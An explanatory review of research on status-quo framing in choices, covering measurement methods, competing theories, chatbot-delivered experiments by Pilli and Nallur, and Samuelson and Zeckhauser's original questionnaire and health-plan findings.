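# How status-quo framing by a chatbot shifts users' choices, compared with neutral presentation

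## What status-quo framing is and how its effect is measured

Status-quo framing presents one option as what a person already has or does, and the others as changes from it. Neutral presentation describes the same options as new, with none marked as current. Researchers have compared the two since the 1980s because people tend to pick an option more often when it is presented as the current state, a tendency usually called status quo bias. Most of the evidence comes from questionnaires. Chatbots now also help people with money and career decisions, and have to word the options they present in some way.

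Take a choice between two teaching jobs. College A is on the east coast of the United States and very prestigious, with a high salary and a fair chance of tenure (a permanent contract). College B is on the west coast and has low prestige, the same high salary and a good chance of tenure. Two researchers at University College Dublin, Pilli and Nallur (2026), in *Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior and Biases with GPT Conversational Agents*, had a chatbot put this choice to people in three ways:

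- **Neutral.** The person has just finished a graduate degree and holds both offers. The options are "College A" and "College B".
- **College A is current.** The person already works at College A, and a colleague elsewhere has come to them with a job opportunity. The options are "Remain at College A" and "Move to College B".
- **College B is current.** The same story, with the person now at College B and free to move to College A.

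The colleges stay the same, but the reference point changes. This is the state against which a person counts outcomes as gains or losses. Someone at College A who switches gives up prestige for better odds of tenure, while someone at College B who switches gives up those odds for prestige. The new graduate has neither job to lose. If people give losses more weight than gains of the same size (loss aversion), that alone could make them more likely to stay.

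On the standard economic account of choice, only features a person cares about should influence what they choose, so neither the order of the options nor their labels should matter. *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making* (Samuelson and Zeckhauser, 1988) set out this prediction and reported the first controlled tests of this kind. On this account, the same share of people should pick College A in all three versions.

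### Why three groups

In this between-subjects design, each participant sees only one version. Someone who answered all three would recognise the two colleges and probably repeat their first answer. When Samuelson and Zeckhauser talked to their participants afterwards, many had not noticed the framing, and those who had thought it should make little difference. Researchers can measure the effect without relying on such reports by assigning versions at random, which makes the groups alike on average, and comparing the groups' choices. This comparison cannot show whether the wording changed a particular participant's choice.

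The baseline is how popular each college is in the neutral group, where neither is the current job. Pilli and Nallur (2026) use the same three versions in *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings*, with the neutral group as the control.

The experiment needs two status-quo groups, one for each college, as well as the neutral group, because the status-quo wording changes more than the label. It also turns a new graduate into a working professor, and perhaps people who imagine themselves as professors care more about prestige. In that case, College A would gain whichever college was the current job. With a real status-quo effect, College A gains when it is the current job and loses when College B is.

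Comparing only the two status-quo groups, without a neutral group, can show that the wording affects choices, but not whether both wordings shift them or one accounts for nearly all of the effect.

People should therefore choose an option most often when it is the status quo, less often when it is presented neutrally, and least often when another option is the status quo. Samuelson and Zeckhauser looked for this ranking in their questionnaires, and Pilli and Nallur adopted it as their criterion for the chatbot.

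With only two options there is a useful piece of arithmetic. Call the share of people who keep whichever option the wording gave them as current the staying rate. Everyone who does not keep College B moves to College A, so College A's share in the non-status-quo position is 100% minus College B's staying rate. The status-quo effect is the difference between an option's share as the status quo and its share when it is not, which gives:

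status-quo effect = (staying rate for A) + (staying rate for B) − 100%

The formula gives the same result for both colleges, so a results table with one row per option reports a single effect twice, and the second row does not confirm the first. With more than two options, the results can differ, because people who leave the status quo can spread across the other options. Samuelson and Zeckhauser's four-option questions therefore needed five versions, one neutral and four that each made a different option the status quo.

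### A high staying rate can mean very little

In another of Pilli and Nallur's scenarios, people decide how to split a road-safety budget between safer cars and safer highways. When the chatbot described a 50/50 split as the current budget, 86% of people chose to keep it. In the neutral group, which wasn't told of a current budget, 77% also chose the even split. Most of the 86% would therefore probably have chosen it without the status-quo wording, which added about 10 percentage points.

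The rival option was 60% for cars and 40% for highways. When it was presented as the current budget, 51% of people chose it, compared with 23% under neutral presentation, so the wording added about 28 points. That is nearly three times the increase for the other option, even though a much smaller share of people kept this one. Ranking the two options by how many people kept the status quo would therefore put their framing effects in the wrong order.

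This is partly because an option that 77% of people already like can gain at most 23 percentage points. Samuelson and Zeckhauser likewise found that less popular options gained most from being presented as the status quo.

If the wording had no effect, the two staying rates would add up to about 100%. They add up to 137%, so the status-quo effect is 37 points. A staying rate of 86% can occur with no effect if only 14% keep the other option when it is the current one.

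In an earlier experiment with the same budget question, described in *The Influence of Prior Discourse on Conversational Agent-Driven Decision-Making*, Pilli and Nallur (2025) found that 39% of participants stayed with a 60/40 split when it was the current budget, while 90% stayed with an even split when that was current. They call this difference statistically significant, but it mostly reflects how much people like an even split. Their table measures the framing effect correctly, by comparing the 39% who chose 60/40 when it was the current budget with the 10% who chose it when it was not. They also sensibly warn that such preferences can mask or exaggerate an effect, and that future experiments should allow for them.

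### Putting a number on the difference

In a hypothetical example, 60% of people choose a job at College A when it is their current job, 50% choose it when the options are presented neutrally, and 40% choose it when their current job is at College B.

The simplest measure is how much the share of users choosing an option changes from the neutral presentation, which is 10 percentage points here. The full status-quo effect is the difference between the option's share when it is presented as the status quo and its share when another option is, which is 20 points.

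The odds ratio compares odds instead of shares. College A's odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5, as the status quo and 40 to 60, or about 0.67, in the non-status-quo position. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 2.25, where 1 would mean no difference. Published odds ratios can be calculated in either direction, so it is worth checking which one was used. For the budget and job choices, Pilli and Nallur's *Emulating* paper prints odds ratios of 0.12 and 2.35 in the same column, although the status-quo option gained in both. The 0.12 presumably uses the opposite option's odds, and its inverse is about 8. Both figures come from a statistical model that adjusts for things like age and sex, so they will not match a hand calculation from the raw counts.

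Cohen's h, named after the statistician Jacob Cohen, is the measure that these studies share. It converts each proportion into an angle and subtracts:

h = 2·arcsin√p₁ − 2·arcsin√p₂

With angles in radians, 60% becomes 1.772 and 40% becomes 1.369, so h, the difference between them, is about 0.40. By convention, an h of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

The conversion is used because equal gaps in percentage points are not equally impressive. Going from 75% to 95% is also a 20-point move, but it cuts the holdouts from a quarter of the group to a twentieth, and h rises to about 0.60. The angle scale stretches differences near 0% and 100%. It also makes random noise depend almost entirely on group size, which helps in planning a study. To have an 80% chance of detecting an h of 0.40 at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher needs roughly 98 people in each of the two groups.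 Pilli and Nallur planned on 42 per group for their 2025 experiment. That gives an 80% chance of detecting an h of about 0.6, but a true effect of 0.40 would be detected slightly less than half the time, so a null result would be weak evidence that the wording had no effect.

The effect size h also depends on which two groups are compared. Samuelson and Zeckhauser ran their significance tests on the status-quo position against the non-status-quo position, and Pilli and Nallur do the same. Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021), who repeated part of the 1988 study in *Revisiting the status quo bias*, also tested status quo against neutral, which they call the stricter test. It is stricter because it measures only part of the difference between the status-quo and non-status-quo positions. In the invented case, h falls from 0.40 to 0.20. The smaller number, which is usually not the headline figure,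 measures what a chatbot changes by calling an option current instead of listing everything as new.

### Defaults, recommendations and list order

A default is the option that takes effect if the person does nothing. An option can be a default or the status quo without being both. A new phone's preset ringtone is a default, but it isn't the status quo for an owner who has never used it before. In the job conversation, College A is the status quo but not a default, because a participant who types nothing has left the question unanswered rather than chosen to stay.

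A recommendation differs from both a default and status-quo framing because the chatbot vouches for an option, and the person may reasonably suppose that it has grounds for doing so. The literature does not always separate the three. In their 2025 paper, Pilli and Nallur illustrate status quo bias with diners who prefer "the chatbot's default suggestion" of a restaurant. That is a recommendation, and perhaps a default if the chatbot would book the table unless told otherwise, but the example does not describe the restaurant as the diners' existing choice. An experiment that varies which restaurant the chatbot suggests would partly measure trust in the chatbot, so its result cannot substitute for a test of status-quo framing.

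List order is harder to separate from status-quo framing, because Samuelson and Zeckhauser always put the status-quo option first, to avoid confusion about which one it was, and the chatbot versions do the same. If people favour the first option in a list, College A would gain when it is the current college and lose when College B is, which is the same pattern a status-quo effect would produce. To address this, Samuelson and Zeckhauser shuffled the options in the neutral version and the alternatives to the status quo, and found no effect of order in either. Pilli and Nallur also wrote their neutral version in both orders. Xiao and colleagues used a cleaner solution, randomising the order in every version. They still found support for the bias in three scenarios out of four, so order is unlikely to explain the whole effect, at least on a questionnaire.

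People may also infer costs from the word "move", which affects the measurement however the options are shuffled. The investment scenario, in which the person inherits a portfolio, states that taxes and broker fees are insignificant. The job scenario has no such statement, and Xiao and colleagues point out that participants could infer the trouble of relocating and building a new network. Those costs favour staying in both status-quo groups, so they count towards the effect, and some of the effect in the job scenario may be a reasonable response to them.

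### The choice as a sequence of turns

Unlike a choice on a questionnaire, a choice in a chat follows earlier conversation. Pilli and Nallur describe a chatbot-mediated choice as a series of alternating turns between the chatbot and the user. The conversation between the greeting and the choice is called the prior dialogue. The chatbot then describes the situation and lists the options at turn *t*. The user replies at turn *t* + 1, and that reply is the data point.

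The framing appears only in turn *t*. In the simpler form of the experiment, the prior dialogue consists of a few yes-or-no questions on a topic such as music ("Do you like listening to pop music?"). Then the chatbot changes the subject, for example to teaching jobs. The researchers kept the topics unrelated so that nothing a person said about pop music could bear on College A. They also scripted the conversation and had a language model, GPT-4o mini, deliver it. Scripting gives them good control over what differs between groups, but they concede that it makes the conversation less natural.

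This also makes the status quo imaginary. The participant does not work at College A and learns of the job in the same message that offers the chance to leave it. In an ordinary conversation, the user would more likely be the one to mention their current job, and the job would be real. Samuelson and Zeckhauser expected a real status quo to produce a stronger bias than a hypothetical one, because people have lived with it and may have defended it to others.

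Xiao and colleagues made participants answer comprehension questions, including one on what the status quo was, before showing them the options. Pilli and Nallur moved such questions to a survey after the chat, to keep the conversation flowing, and used the answers to decide whose data to keep. Their participants therefore weren't reminded of the status quo again just before choosing, which is closer to how people use a chatbot. But if one wording is harder to remember than another, dropping people based on their answers leaves groups that are no longer quite the ones random assignment created.

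## Theories of why an existing option attracts choices

The most common explanation for the status-quo effect is loss aversion. On this account, people who already work at College A give more weight to the prestige they would lose by leaving than to an equal gain in tenure. Other researchers explain the effect by switching costs, by what people infer from the wording, or by inertia. All these accounts predict that people choose College A more often when they already work there, but they differ on when the effect should shrink and whether people who stay are making a mistake.

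### Loss aversion with numbers

The standard model comes from Tversky and Kahneman (1991), in *Loss Aversion in Riskless Choice*. In it, people compare an option with their reference point one feature at a time. Masatlioglu and Ok (2013), in *A Canonical Model of Choice with Initial Endowments*, write the value of an option y, for someone whose reference point is x, as

Uₓ(y) = u₁(y₁ − x₁) + u₂(y₂ − x₂) + …

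with one term for each feature. Each u is zero when nothing changes, and it falls further for a loss than it rises for a gain of the same size.

Suppose two colleges offer the same salary, but College A scores 8 on prestige and 4 on tenure, while College B scores 4 on prestige and 8 on tenure. These scores are invented. In this example, a loss counts twice as much as a gain of the same size.

- **The new graduate** has neither job, so take a reference point of zero. College A is worth 8 + 4 = 12 and College B is worth 4 + 8 = 12, a tie.
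- **Someone at College A** who moves gains 4 on tenure and loses 4 on prestige, which counts as 8. The total is −4, and staying is worth 0, so they stay.
- **Someone at College B** faces the same sum in reverse and also stays.

If College B's tenure score rises to 14, someone at College A who moves gains 10 and loses 8, so this time they move. The new graduate also picks College B, by 18 to 12, and someone already at College B stays. Everyone ends up at College B whatever the wording, so the status-quo effect is zero.

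In this model, the framing only matters to people who find the choice fairly close. With these numbers, a person at College A stays if College B's tenure score is below 12, and a person at College B stays if it is above 6. Between 6 and 12, people keep their current job, whichever it is.

Real participants would give College B's tenure different scores. The status-quo effect in an experiment would be the share whose score falls between 6 and 12. If that is 30% of people, the two staying rates add up to 130%. Counting losses triple would widen the range to roughly 5.3 to 16, which would include more people. So a large effect can come from strong loss aversion or from many people being nearly undecided, and the counts alone are not enough to tell which.

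### Trouble with the model

Masatlioglu and Ok doubt that the model suits job offers, because it requires features that an outsider can observe and measure. An outsider can't measure how much a particular professor values the prestige of College A.

They also object that the model has no true neutral case. The new graduate's zero is a reference point like any other, which causes problems when each extra gain adds less value than the last, as in most versions that researchers have fitted to data. In their example, a mug is worth 1, a gain of x dollars is worth x^0.8, and losses again count double. A person who owns nothing chooses between a mug with $100 and no mug with $103. The first is worth 1 + 100^0.8, or about 40.81, and the second 103^0.8, or about 40.76, so the person takes the mug and the $100. If then offered the $103 in exchange, the person swaps, because losing the mug counts as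 −2 while gaining $3 counts as 3^0.8, or about 2.41.

That is the opposite of status quo bias, because the person abandons an option they had just preferred, and only because they now own it. Adding three dollars to a hundred feels like very little when gains are counted from zero, but much more when those are the first three dollars gained. The margin in the example is thin, but Masatlioglu and Ok show that cases like it exist whenever the value of gains tapers off. Only the straight-line version, used in the college example, always agrees with status quo bias, and they consider it too restrictive for a general theory.

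Their alternative has two steps. A person with a current job first discards every offer that is unacceptable given that job, then picks the best of what remains, using a ranking that doesn't depend on the current job. A person without a job skips the first step, so the theory also covers neutral presentation. They derive this procedure from a few assumptions about behaviour (axioms). Choices that share the same status quo must be consistent. In a choice between two options, being the status quo can help an option but never hurt it. A status quo bad enough to lose to every alternative doesn't affect the final choice.

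In one strict version, people move only to an option that is at least as good on every feature. Because College B has less prestige, such a person would never leave College A for it, even if College B's tenure score were 14 or 100. In a looser version, people accept losses up to some limit on each feature. Under loss aversion, by contrast, enough tenure always makes up for the lost prestige in the college example. An experimenter could therefore raise College B's tenure score in steps and see whether some people stay at College A however high the score gets.

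The two theories also differ on the endowment effect, the tendency of owners to ask more for an object than they would pay to get it. Tversky and Kahneman's model always implies this gap, while Masatlioglu and Ok's allows status quo bias without it. Masatlioglu and Ok point to findings that the gap tends to disappear among experienced traders. If those traders still favoured what they already held, loss aversion could not be the reason.

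### Costs, hints and inertia

People may keep an existing option because switching is expensive, as with moving house, or because the alternative is uncertain, as with a new job. Staying would then be sensible, and no psychological bias would be needed to explain it. Xiao and colleagues found some support for this account in the one scenario that showed little or no bias, the choice of colour for a car on order. A buyer can easily change the colour and knows what they will get. But the original 1988 study did find a bias for car colours, and choosing a colour differs from choosing a job in many other ways. The investment scenario counts against this account, since it rules out meaningful costs and people still favoured the status quo. Xiao and colleagues conclude that costs and uncertainty can't explain the bias on their own, although they allow that people may assume they know more about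 their current workplace than about another.

People may also take the wording as a hint about which option is recommended. *Recommendations Implicit in Policy Defaults* (McKenzie, Liersch and Finkelstein, 2006) reports experiments on organ donation and retirement saving. Participants playing policymakers tended to set the default they personally favoured, and other participants guessed the policymakers' views from the default, so a default can work partly as advice. A preregistered replication with 602 Americans, *People make inferences from policy decisions regarding default options*, added a condition in which policymakers set no default. Participants there still inferred the policymakers' views, so leaving out a default doesn't stop people from looking for a hint. They also saw not enrolling people by default as closer to having no default than enrolling them by default.

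This explanation only partly applies to status-quo framing. When a chatbot describes a road-safety budget as the current one, a reader can reasonably suppose that a commission of experts chose it for good reasons. In the job question, only the imaginary professor has endorsed College A, by taking the job there, so any hint would have to come from that choice. People who read hints into wording should therefore show a stronger effect for the budget than for the jobs, if the options in both questions are otherwise equally closely matched. The options probably aren't, so the published results are hard to use as a test of this explanation.

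Gal (2006), in *A psychological law of inertia and the illusion of loss aversion*, thinks that loss aversion isn't needed to explain why people keep what they have. He argues that people don't change anything without a motive, and an equally good alternative doesn't give them one. Because preferences are vague, this applies to more than exact ties, which are rare. Someone may have no clear preference between a mug and $3, or between the same mug and $7. At any price in that range, they will keep whichever they have.

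Gal asked 110 undergraduates to imagine owning a quarter from either the Denver or the Philadelphia mint, and offered to swap it for one from the other city with almost no effort. More than 85% kept their coin. Loss aversion doesn't predict this, since its proponents say that people don't feel a loss when they exchange an item for a nearly identical one. The experiment shows that people can favour the status quo when they have nothing to lose, but not that inertia also explains why a professor stays at College A when leaving would mean giving up a lot.

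Another study that Gal discusses found that most people traded an item for an identical one when the experimenter added a nickel, but fewer did when the items were different. This fits his account, because a nickel settles a choice between two identical mugs but does little for someone who can't decide between a mug and a pen.

Gal also tried to separate the effect of losses from the effect of change. Fewer than 2% of 133 students would accept an even chance of winning or losing $100, and the typical student wanted a possible win of $500 to risk losing $100. Yet when the same students divided an imaginary $100 between a safe 3% return and a double-or-nothing gamble, more than three-quarters put at least some of it on the gamble. Gal argues that refusing the bet keeps things as they are, while the investment question has no status quo. The tasks differ in other ways, though, and putting $10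 of the $100 on a gamble risks much less than betting all of it. Still, about a quarter of the students staked the full amount, which is harder to explain if people are loss averse.

For the college question, inertia and loss aversion predict almost the same thing. Both imply that people keep their current job across a range of near-ties and leave it only when they prefer the alternative strongly enough. Gal would say that a person whose tenure score for College B lies between 6 and 12 has no clear preference, while Tversky and Kahneman would say that this person minds losing the prestige.

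### Attention, regret and the order of reasons

A person facing twenty phone plans won't study them all, but they will surely consider the one they have. Dean, Kıbrıs and Masatlioglu (2016), in *Limited Attention and Status Quo Bias*, combine this idea with the two-step procedure of Masatlioglu and Ok. In their model, people always consider the status quo but may overlook other options, and they overlook more of them as the list gets longer. The bias should therefore grow with the number of options.

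In a laboratory test, 66 people chose between a lottery they already held and one alternative. They also chose from a longer list that added eighteen clearly worse lotteries to those two. Anyone reading carefully should have chosen the same lottery both times, but 29% took the alternative from the short list and kept the status quo when choosing from the long one. Only 6% were inconsistent in a way that limited attention can't explain. If people had been choosing at random between the two good lotteries, the two kinds of inconsistency should have been about equally common.

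The basic version of the theory assumes that people notice both options when there are only two. If working at College A makes someone turn down College B, the only alternative, the theory's explanation is that the person notices College B but rules it out in the first step of the two-step procedure. Attention matters more when there are many options, such as when a chatbot lists a dozen pension funds.

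Dean and colleagues also show that presenting options in stages can change what a person chooses. In their example, a person with no health insurance would refuse to jump straight to full cover but would accept basic cover. If all three choices appear at once, the person overlooks the basic plan and stays uninsured. If only the basic plan is offered first, they take it and are then willing to move up to full cover. The example is theoretical, with preferences chosen to produce this result. A conversation naturally presents choices in stages, so the order in which a chatbot brings up options could matter even if it never calls any of them current.

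People may also stay with an existing option to avoid regret. According to the research that Xiao and colleagues review, people often feel worse about a bad outcome when they caused it by acting than when they let it happen. A professor who moves to College B and is then refused tenure may expect to blame themselves more than one who is refused after staying put. In most experiments, keeping the status quo also means doing nothing, so it is hard to tell which of the two people prefer. Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron separated them in 1992 by describing situations that would change unless somebody acted, and found that people still favoured doing nothing. In the chatbot experiments, participants have to type an answer whichever option they choose, so any preference for inaction must come from the imagined story, in which moving house is a much bigger act than staying.

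Johnson, Häubl and Keinan (2007), in *Aspects of Endowment*, trace the endowment effect to memory. They suggest that people decide by asking themselves questions in sequence, such as "why keep this?" and "why give it up?", and that answering the first makes it harder to think of answers to the next. Owners start with reasons to keep, so they think of more of them. When the researchers reversed the order of the questions, the gap in value between owners and non-owners disappeared. They also produced a similar gap among people who owned nothing. In the job example, the wording "Remain at College A" would lead a person to think first about what is good there. If so, the extra weight on losses in the worked example may describe the outcome well without causing it.

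Xiao and colleagues discuss other possible explanations, including familiarity, the unthinking assumption that whatever exists must be good, and the wish to justify past decisions. Familiarity and the wish to justify past decisions can explain little in the chatbot experiments, because the job is imaginary, but they could matter a good deal for someone who has really worked at College A for ten years. Xiao and colleagues don't think any one factor fully explains the bias, and several could affect the same person.

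### When staying is a mistake

Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, define "status quo bias" as an inappropriate preference for an option merely because it preserves the status quo. By this definition, a measured status-quo effect isn't necessarily a bias. They discuss an experiment in which students received either a mug or a chocolate bar at random, and about 90% declined to swap. Because the gifts were random, about half the students should have received the item they liked less. But the students may have grown attached to their gifts, and Bostrom and Ord accept that keeping something you have come to like isn't irrational. They find attachment a less likely explanation when the status quo is an imaginary investment.

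Their reversal test is a way to detect the irrational kind. Someone who thinks that increasing a quantity would make things worse overall is asked whether decreasing it would also make things worse. If they say yes, they believe that the present level is better than those on either side, and they should be able to explain why. Most possible levels are not better than those on either side, so it would be a coincidence if the existing one were. A person with no explanation has reason to suspect a bias.

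Bostrom and Ord devised the test for a debate about enhancing human intelligence, but it also fits the road-safety budget. A commissioner who has inherited a 60/40 split and rejects both 50/50 and 70/30 needs to explain why 60/40 is better than either. The test doesn't fit the choice between two colleges, because that choice has no quantity to raise or lower. There, researchers can test for the same bias by making a different college the status quo for each group. If most people in both groups stay at the college they started from, the colleges' merits can't explain it.

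A person can often pass the test by arguing that change may be costly or risky, or that the present level may have come about through a process that tends to find good ones. To answer these arguments, Bostrom and Ord add a second test. In it, a chemical in the water supply is about to lower everyone's intelligence, and a permanent treatment would exactly cancel the damage. Most people would accept the treatment. Years later the chemical is about to vanish, and because the treatment is permanent, everyone will end up cleverer than they were at the start. Someone who wouldn't want to undo the treatment then would struggle to explain why the same increase would have been bad in the first place.

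Clarke (2016) argues that the reversal test needs modifying, that Bostrom and Ord missed a way to meet its burden of proof, and that the test is useful in fewer situations than they think.

Nebel makes a more direct challenge in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, arguing that favouring the status quo is sometimes fully rational. On some theories, rationality depends only on a person's preferences and how they fit together. Nebel thinks these theories give no plausible grounds for calling someone irrational for preferring to keep what they have. Staying at College A and moving there from College B are different events, so a person can prefer to stay at whichever college they already attend without contradicting themselves. On other theories, some things are worth caring about whether or not a person cares about them. Nebel suggests that valuable things that already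 exist may deserve some loyalty of this kind. Many people would refuse to destroy a good painting to make room for a slightly better one, and they don't regard the refusal as a mistake.

This defence is strongest for a real job, where a professor has come to value colleagues and students. In the chatbot experiments, College A doesn't exist, so there is nothing to be loyal to. Samuelson and Zeckhauser's participants also thought the framing should make little difference, so they did not want it to influence their choices.

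A real professor at College A has the same colleagues and would face the same moving costs whether a chatbot writes "Remain at College A" or "College A". These are reasons to stay, but they don't justify being more likely to stay under one wording than the other, unless the wording tells the professor something new or reminds them of a moving cost they had forgotten. The experiments can't directly isolate the effect of the wording, because the story changes along with the labels.

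### Telling the accounts apart in a chat

Some of these explanations are easier to test with a chatbot, because an experimenter can change who appears to be speaking without changing the options. The claims below are predictions from the theories, not findings.

If people take the wording as a hint, the effect should be larger when they believe the chatbot has expert knowledge. It should be smaller when they believe its operator profits if they stay, as a pension company might when its chatbot offers to "keep your current fund". Suspicious customers might even move away from that fund. Loss aversion predicts no such differences, since the customer gives up the same fund in every case. The budget question suits this test better than the job question, because people could believe that an expert helped set the current budget. Each version of the chatbot would need its own neutral group, because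 people may also read more or less carefully when they think the chatbot is an expert.

Other changes bear on the remaining accounts:

| Change to the experiment | The effect should shrink if it comes from | It should remain if it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| A lottery, not a person, set the current budget | Hints in the wording | Loss aversion or inertia |
| The new college pays every cost of moving | Switching costs | Loss aversion |
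| The two jobs are almost identical | Loss aversion | Inertia |
| The current job ends unless the person renews it | Regret over acting | Loss aversion |
| The user gives reasons to move before reasons to stay | The order of reasons | A fixed extra weight on losses |
| The user restates every option on a long list before choosing | Limited attention | Loss aversion or inertia |

These tests would need far more participants than the roughly 98 per group that give an 80% chance of detecting an effect of h = 0.40. Testing whether some change cuts the effect from 0.40 to 0.20 requires comparing two differences, each with its own random noise. An 80% chance of detecting that reduction takes about 785 people in each of four groups, or more than 3,100 in all.

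## Questionnaire experiments and field data from before chatbots

Samuelson and Zeckhauser gave their questionnaire to 486 students in economics classes at Boston University and Harvard, more than three-quarters of them first-year MBA students. They had 20 to 25 minutes in class to make hypothetical choices and were not paid. Six questions offered a fixed list of options: how to split a road-safety budget, where to invest an inheritance, what price to bid for an army mattress contract, which teaching job to take, how to expand a state's prisons and which colour of Volvo to accept.

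Each question came with two, three or four options. Counting every neutral version and every choice of status quo, each question had fifteen versions, so some groups had fewer than 20 people. The status quo always came first on the list.

### Large effects in small groups

Pilli and Nallur later adapted three of these questions for a chatbot. These are the 1988 results for two-option versions of the three:

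| Option (and its rival) | As the status quo | Neutral | Non-status-quo position | Status-quo effect | Cohen's h, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60/40 safety budget (50/50) | 11 of 18 (61%) | 11 of 24 (46%) | 4 of 17 (24%) | 38 points | 0.78 (0.12 to 1.44) |
| Moderate-risk company (high-risk company) | 27 of 43 (63%) | 15 of 25 (60%) | 21 of 48 (44%) | 19 points | 0.38 (−0.03 to 0.80) |
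| East Coast college (West Coast college) | 16 of 20 (80%) | 23 of 31 (74%) | 8 of 38 (21%) | 59 points | 1.26 (0.72 to 1.80) |

All three effects are in the expected direction, but the intervals are wide, and the one for the investments includes zero.

Nearly all of the 59-point effect for the teaching jobs comes from the less prestigious West Coast college. The East Coast college gained only 6 points over neutral presentation when it was the current job. The West Coast college was chosen by 8 of 31 people (26%) under neutral presentation and by 30 of 38 (79%) when it was the current job. But when two more colleges were on offer, only 3 of 25 people stayed there.

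Across all twelve two-option pairs, the average effect is about 20 points, ranging from −12 for one pair of car colours to 59 for these two colleges. The three pairs in the table average 39 points, while the other nine average 14. Pilli and Nallur chose their scenarios because those scenarios had shown the bias consistently in 1988 and again in 2021. Questions picked for strong past results tend to give weaker ones when repeated, because some of the original strength was luck. A smaller effect in a chat would therefore be poor evidence that chatting weakens the bias.

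Samuelson and Zeckhauser also counted how many options followed the predicted ranking of the three positions. In the two-option versions, 8 of the 12 pairs did, compared with about 2 expected by chance. In the versions with three or four options, 30 of 42 options did.

### A rule for the size of the effect

To summarise the results for all 66 options, Samuelson and Zeckhauser fitted two straight lines with the same slope:

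share as the status quo = 0.17 + 0.83 × neutral share

share in the non-status-quo position = 0.83 × neutral share

If 50% of people choose an option under neutral presentation, then by this rule 58.5% choose it when it is the status quo (0.17 + 0.83 × 0.50) and 41.5% when another option is. For an option with 10% neutral support, the shares are 25.3% and 8.3%. The status-quo effect, the difference between these two shares, is 17 points for both options. Compared with neutral presentation, however, the first option gains 8.5 points as the status quo, while the second gains 15.3, which more than doubles its support.

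The rule works as if 17 people in every 100 keep the current option, whatever it is, and the other 83 choose as they would under neutral presentation. If the current option has 50% support under neutral presentation, about half of the 17 would have chosen it without the framing. If it has 10% support, fewer than two of them would have, so the framing changes the choices of nearly all 17. In general, the framing raises the current option's share by 0.17 × (1 − neutral share). We can't tell from the counts whether people really divide into these two groups, since a small effect on everyone could produce similar totals.

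If the rule carried over to a chatbot, calling a fund "your current fund" would raise its share of choices most when few customers would pick it from a neutral list.

The same lines fitted questions with two, three and four options, without significant differences. Samuelson and Zeckhauser still describe the bias as stronger when there are more options, because they compare the gain with an option's neutral support. In their example of an election with four equally popular candidates, the rule would give each challenger 20.5% of the vote and the incumbent 38.5%, about half as much again as the neutral 25%. In a two-way race, the incumbent's share would rise by less than a fifth, from 50% to 59%. But in both elections, a candidate would get about 18 percentage points more as the incumbent than as a challenger. Dean and colleagues' theory of limited attention predicts that this gap grows as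 lists get longer, but going from two options to four may not be enough to test that.

The rule summarizes an average, and results for individual questions can be far from it. It predicts that 38% would choose the job at the less prestigious West Coast college when it was the status quo, but 79% did.

### When the answer is a number

In another question, participants played a water commissioner dividing 450,000 acre-feet of water between a town and farmers during a drought. An acre-foot covers one acre to a depth of one foot. The town wanted 260,000 acre-feet, and the farmers said they needed more than 350,000. The versions of the question differed only in how the previous commissioner had divided the water in the last drought.

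| Town's previous allocation | People | Average new allocation | Share giving the town at least 200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 60 | 153,000 | 24% |
| 200,000 | 67 | about 190,000 | 65% |
| 300,000 | 61 | 200,000 | 72% |

Samuelson and Zeckhauser state the middle average as 183,000, but their printed distribution of answers implies about 190,000. Either way, a difference of 200,000 in the old allocation moved the new one by a little under 50,000, or about a quarter as much.

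This question had no neutral version, and a commissioner could reasonably treat a decision made during a similar drought as evidence of what the town needs.

A question about office rent measured the size of the effect. Participants imagined running a consulting firm and considered moving between an older building and a newer, better one. In most versions, the new landlord would pay for the move. The 75 people already in the newer building wanted their rent cut by an average of 22.4% before they would leave it. The 58 people in the older building would pay more for the newer one, but their offers averaged 10.1% on the same scale, less than half the cut the other group wanted.

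### A status quo that people chose themselves

In these questions, the story supplied the status quo. A second part of the questionnaire let participants create their own, by leasing aircraft for a small airline for one year and then again for the next. Changing the fleet between years cost nothing. Some participants received a good economic forecast for the first year and a bad one for the second, while others received the reverse.

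In the version that Samuelson and Zeckhauser designed as the cleanest test, 87% of people leased a large fleet when the first year's forecast was good, but only 66% did when a good forecast followed a bad year. When the forecast was bad, 62% leased a large fleet in the first year and 79% did after a good year. So in the second year, people expecting bad conditions leased large fleets more often than people expecting good ones.

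People staying close to their first fleet would explain this result, but so could other things. As Samuelson and Zeckhauser acknowledge, people who have just had a bad year may not trust a good forecast, although they worded the question to try to prevent this. The second-year list also had two extra fleet sizes. Three other versions of the airline question gave mixed results, with one showing a slight difference in the opposite direction.

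A classroom exercise more directly compares choosing a status quo with inheriting one. Half of a class decided whether to launch a product, and more than 90% did. They then learned that sales had disappointed, and about 60% kept investing. The other half received the same information, except that a different group of managers had launched the product, and only about 35% kept investing. Samuelson and Zeckhauser ran the exercise several times but don't report the number of students. The product was already on the market for both halves, so the difference suggests that people hold on more firmly to a status quo they chose themselves.

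### Health plans and pensions

Real choices have no neutral version, so Samuelson and Zeckhauser used new employees' health plan choices as a substitute. New employees have no current plan with that employer, so if longer-serving colleagues of the same age choose differently, their existing plan may be the reason. The comparison only works if the plans people prefer have changed over time, because otherwise the two groups would choose alike even if nobody reconsidered.

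At Harvard, preferences had changed a great deal. In 1980, 62% of enrolled employees had the standard Blue Cross/Blue Shield plan, which let them choose their own doctors. By 1986 its share was 30%, as other plans grew and new ones arrived. The decline came mainly from new employees:

| Age | Share of newcomers in the standard Blue Cross plan | Share of longer-serving employees in it |
|---|---|---|
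| 21 to 31 | 6.4% | 27.4% |
| 32 to 41 | 12.4% | 33.0% |
| 42 to 51 | 22.7% | 43.1% |
| 52 to 61 | 24.7% | 50.0% |

The newcomers first enrolled in 1985 or 1986. The others had enrolled before 1980, or before 1983 in the youngest group. In most years, only 3% to 4% of employees switched plans. Samuelson and Zeckhauser calculate that employees would have had to switch about ten times as often for the plans of those who enrolled earlier to come close to the newcomers' choices.

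This is a large difference, but leaving Blue Cross could mean leaving a doctor, and a new employee often has no local doctor to lose. In 1985 a cheaper Blue Cross plan appeared, with higher deductibles (the costs a patient pays before the insurance does) but the same freedom to choose a doctor. About 5% of all enrolled employees moved to it from the standard plan within a year. Samuelson and Zeckhauser suggest that people preferred a small step to a familiar plan, and also mention the time it takes to compare several unfamiliar plans. But wanting to keep their doctors would explain the move just as well.

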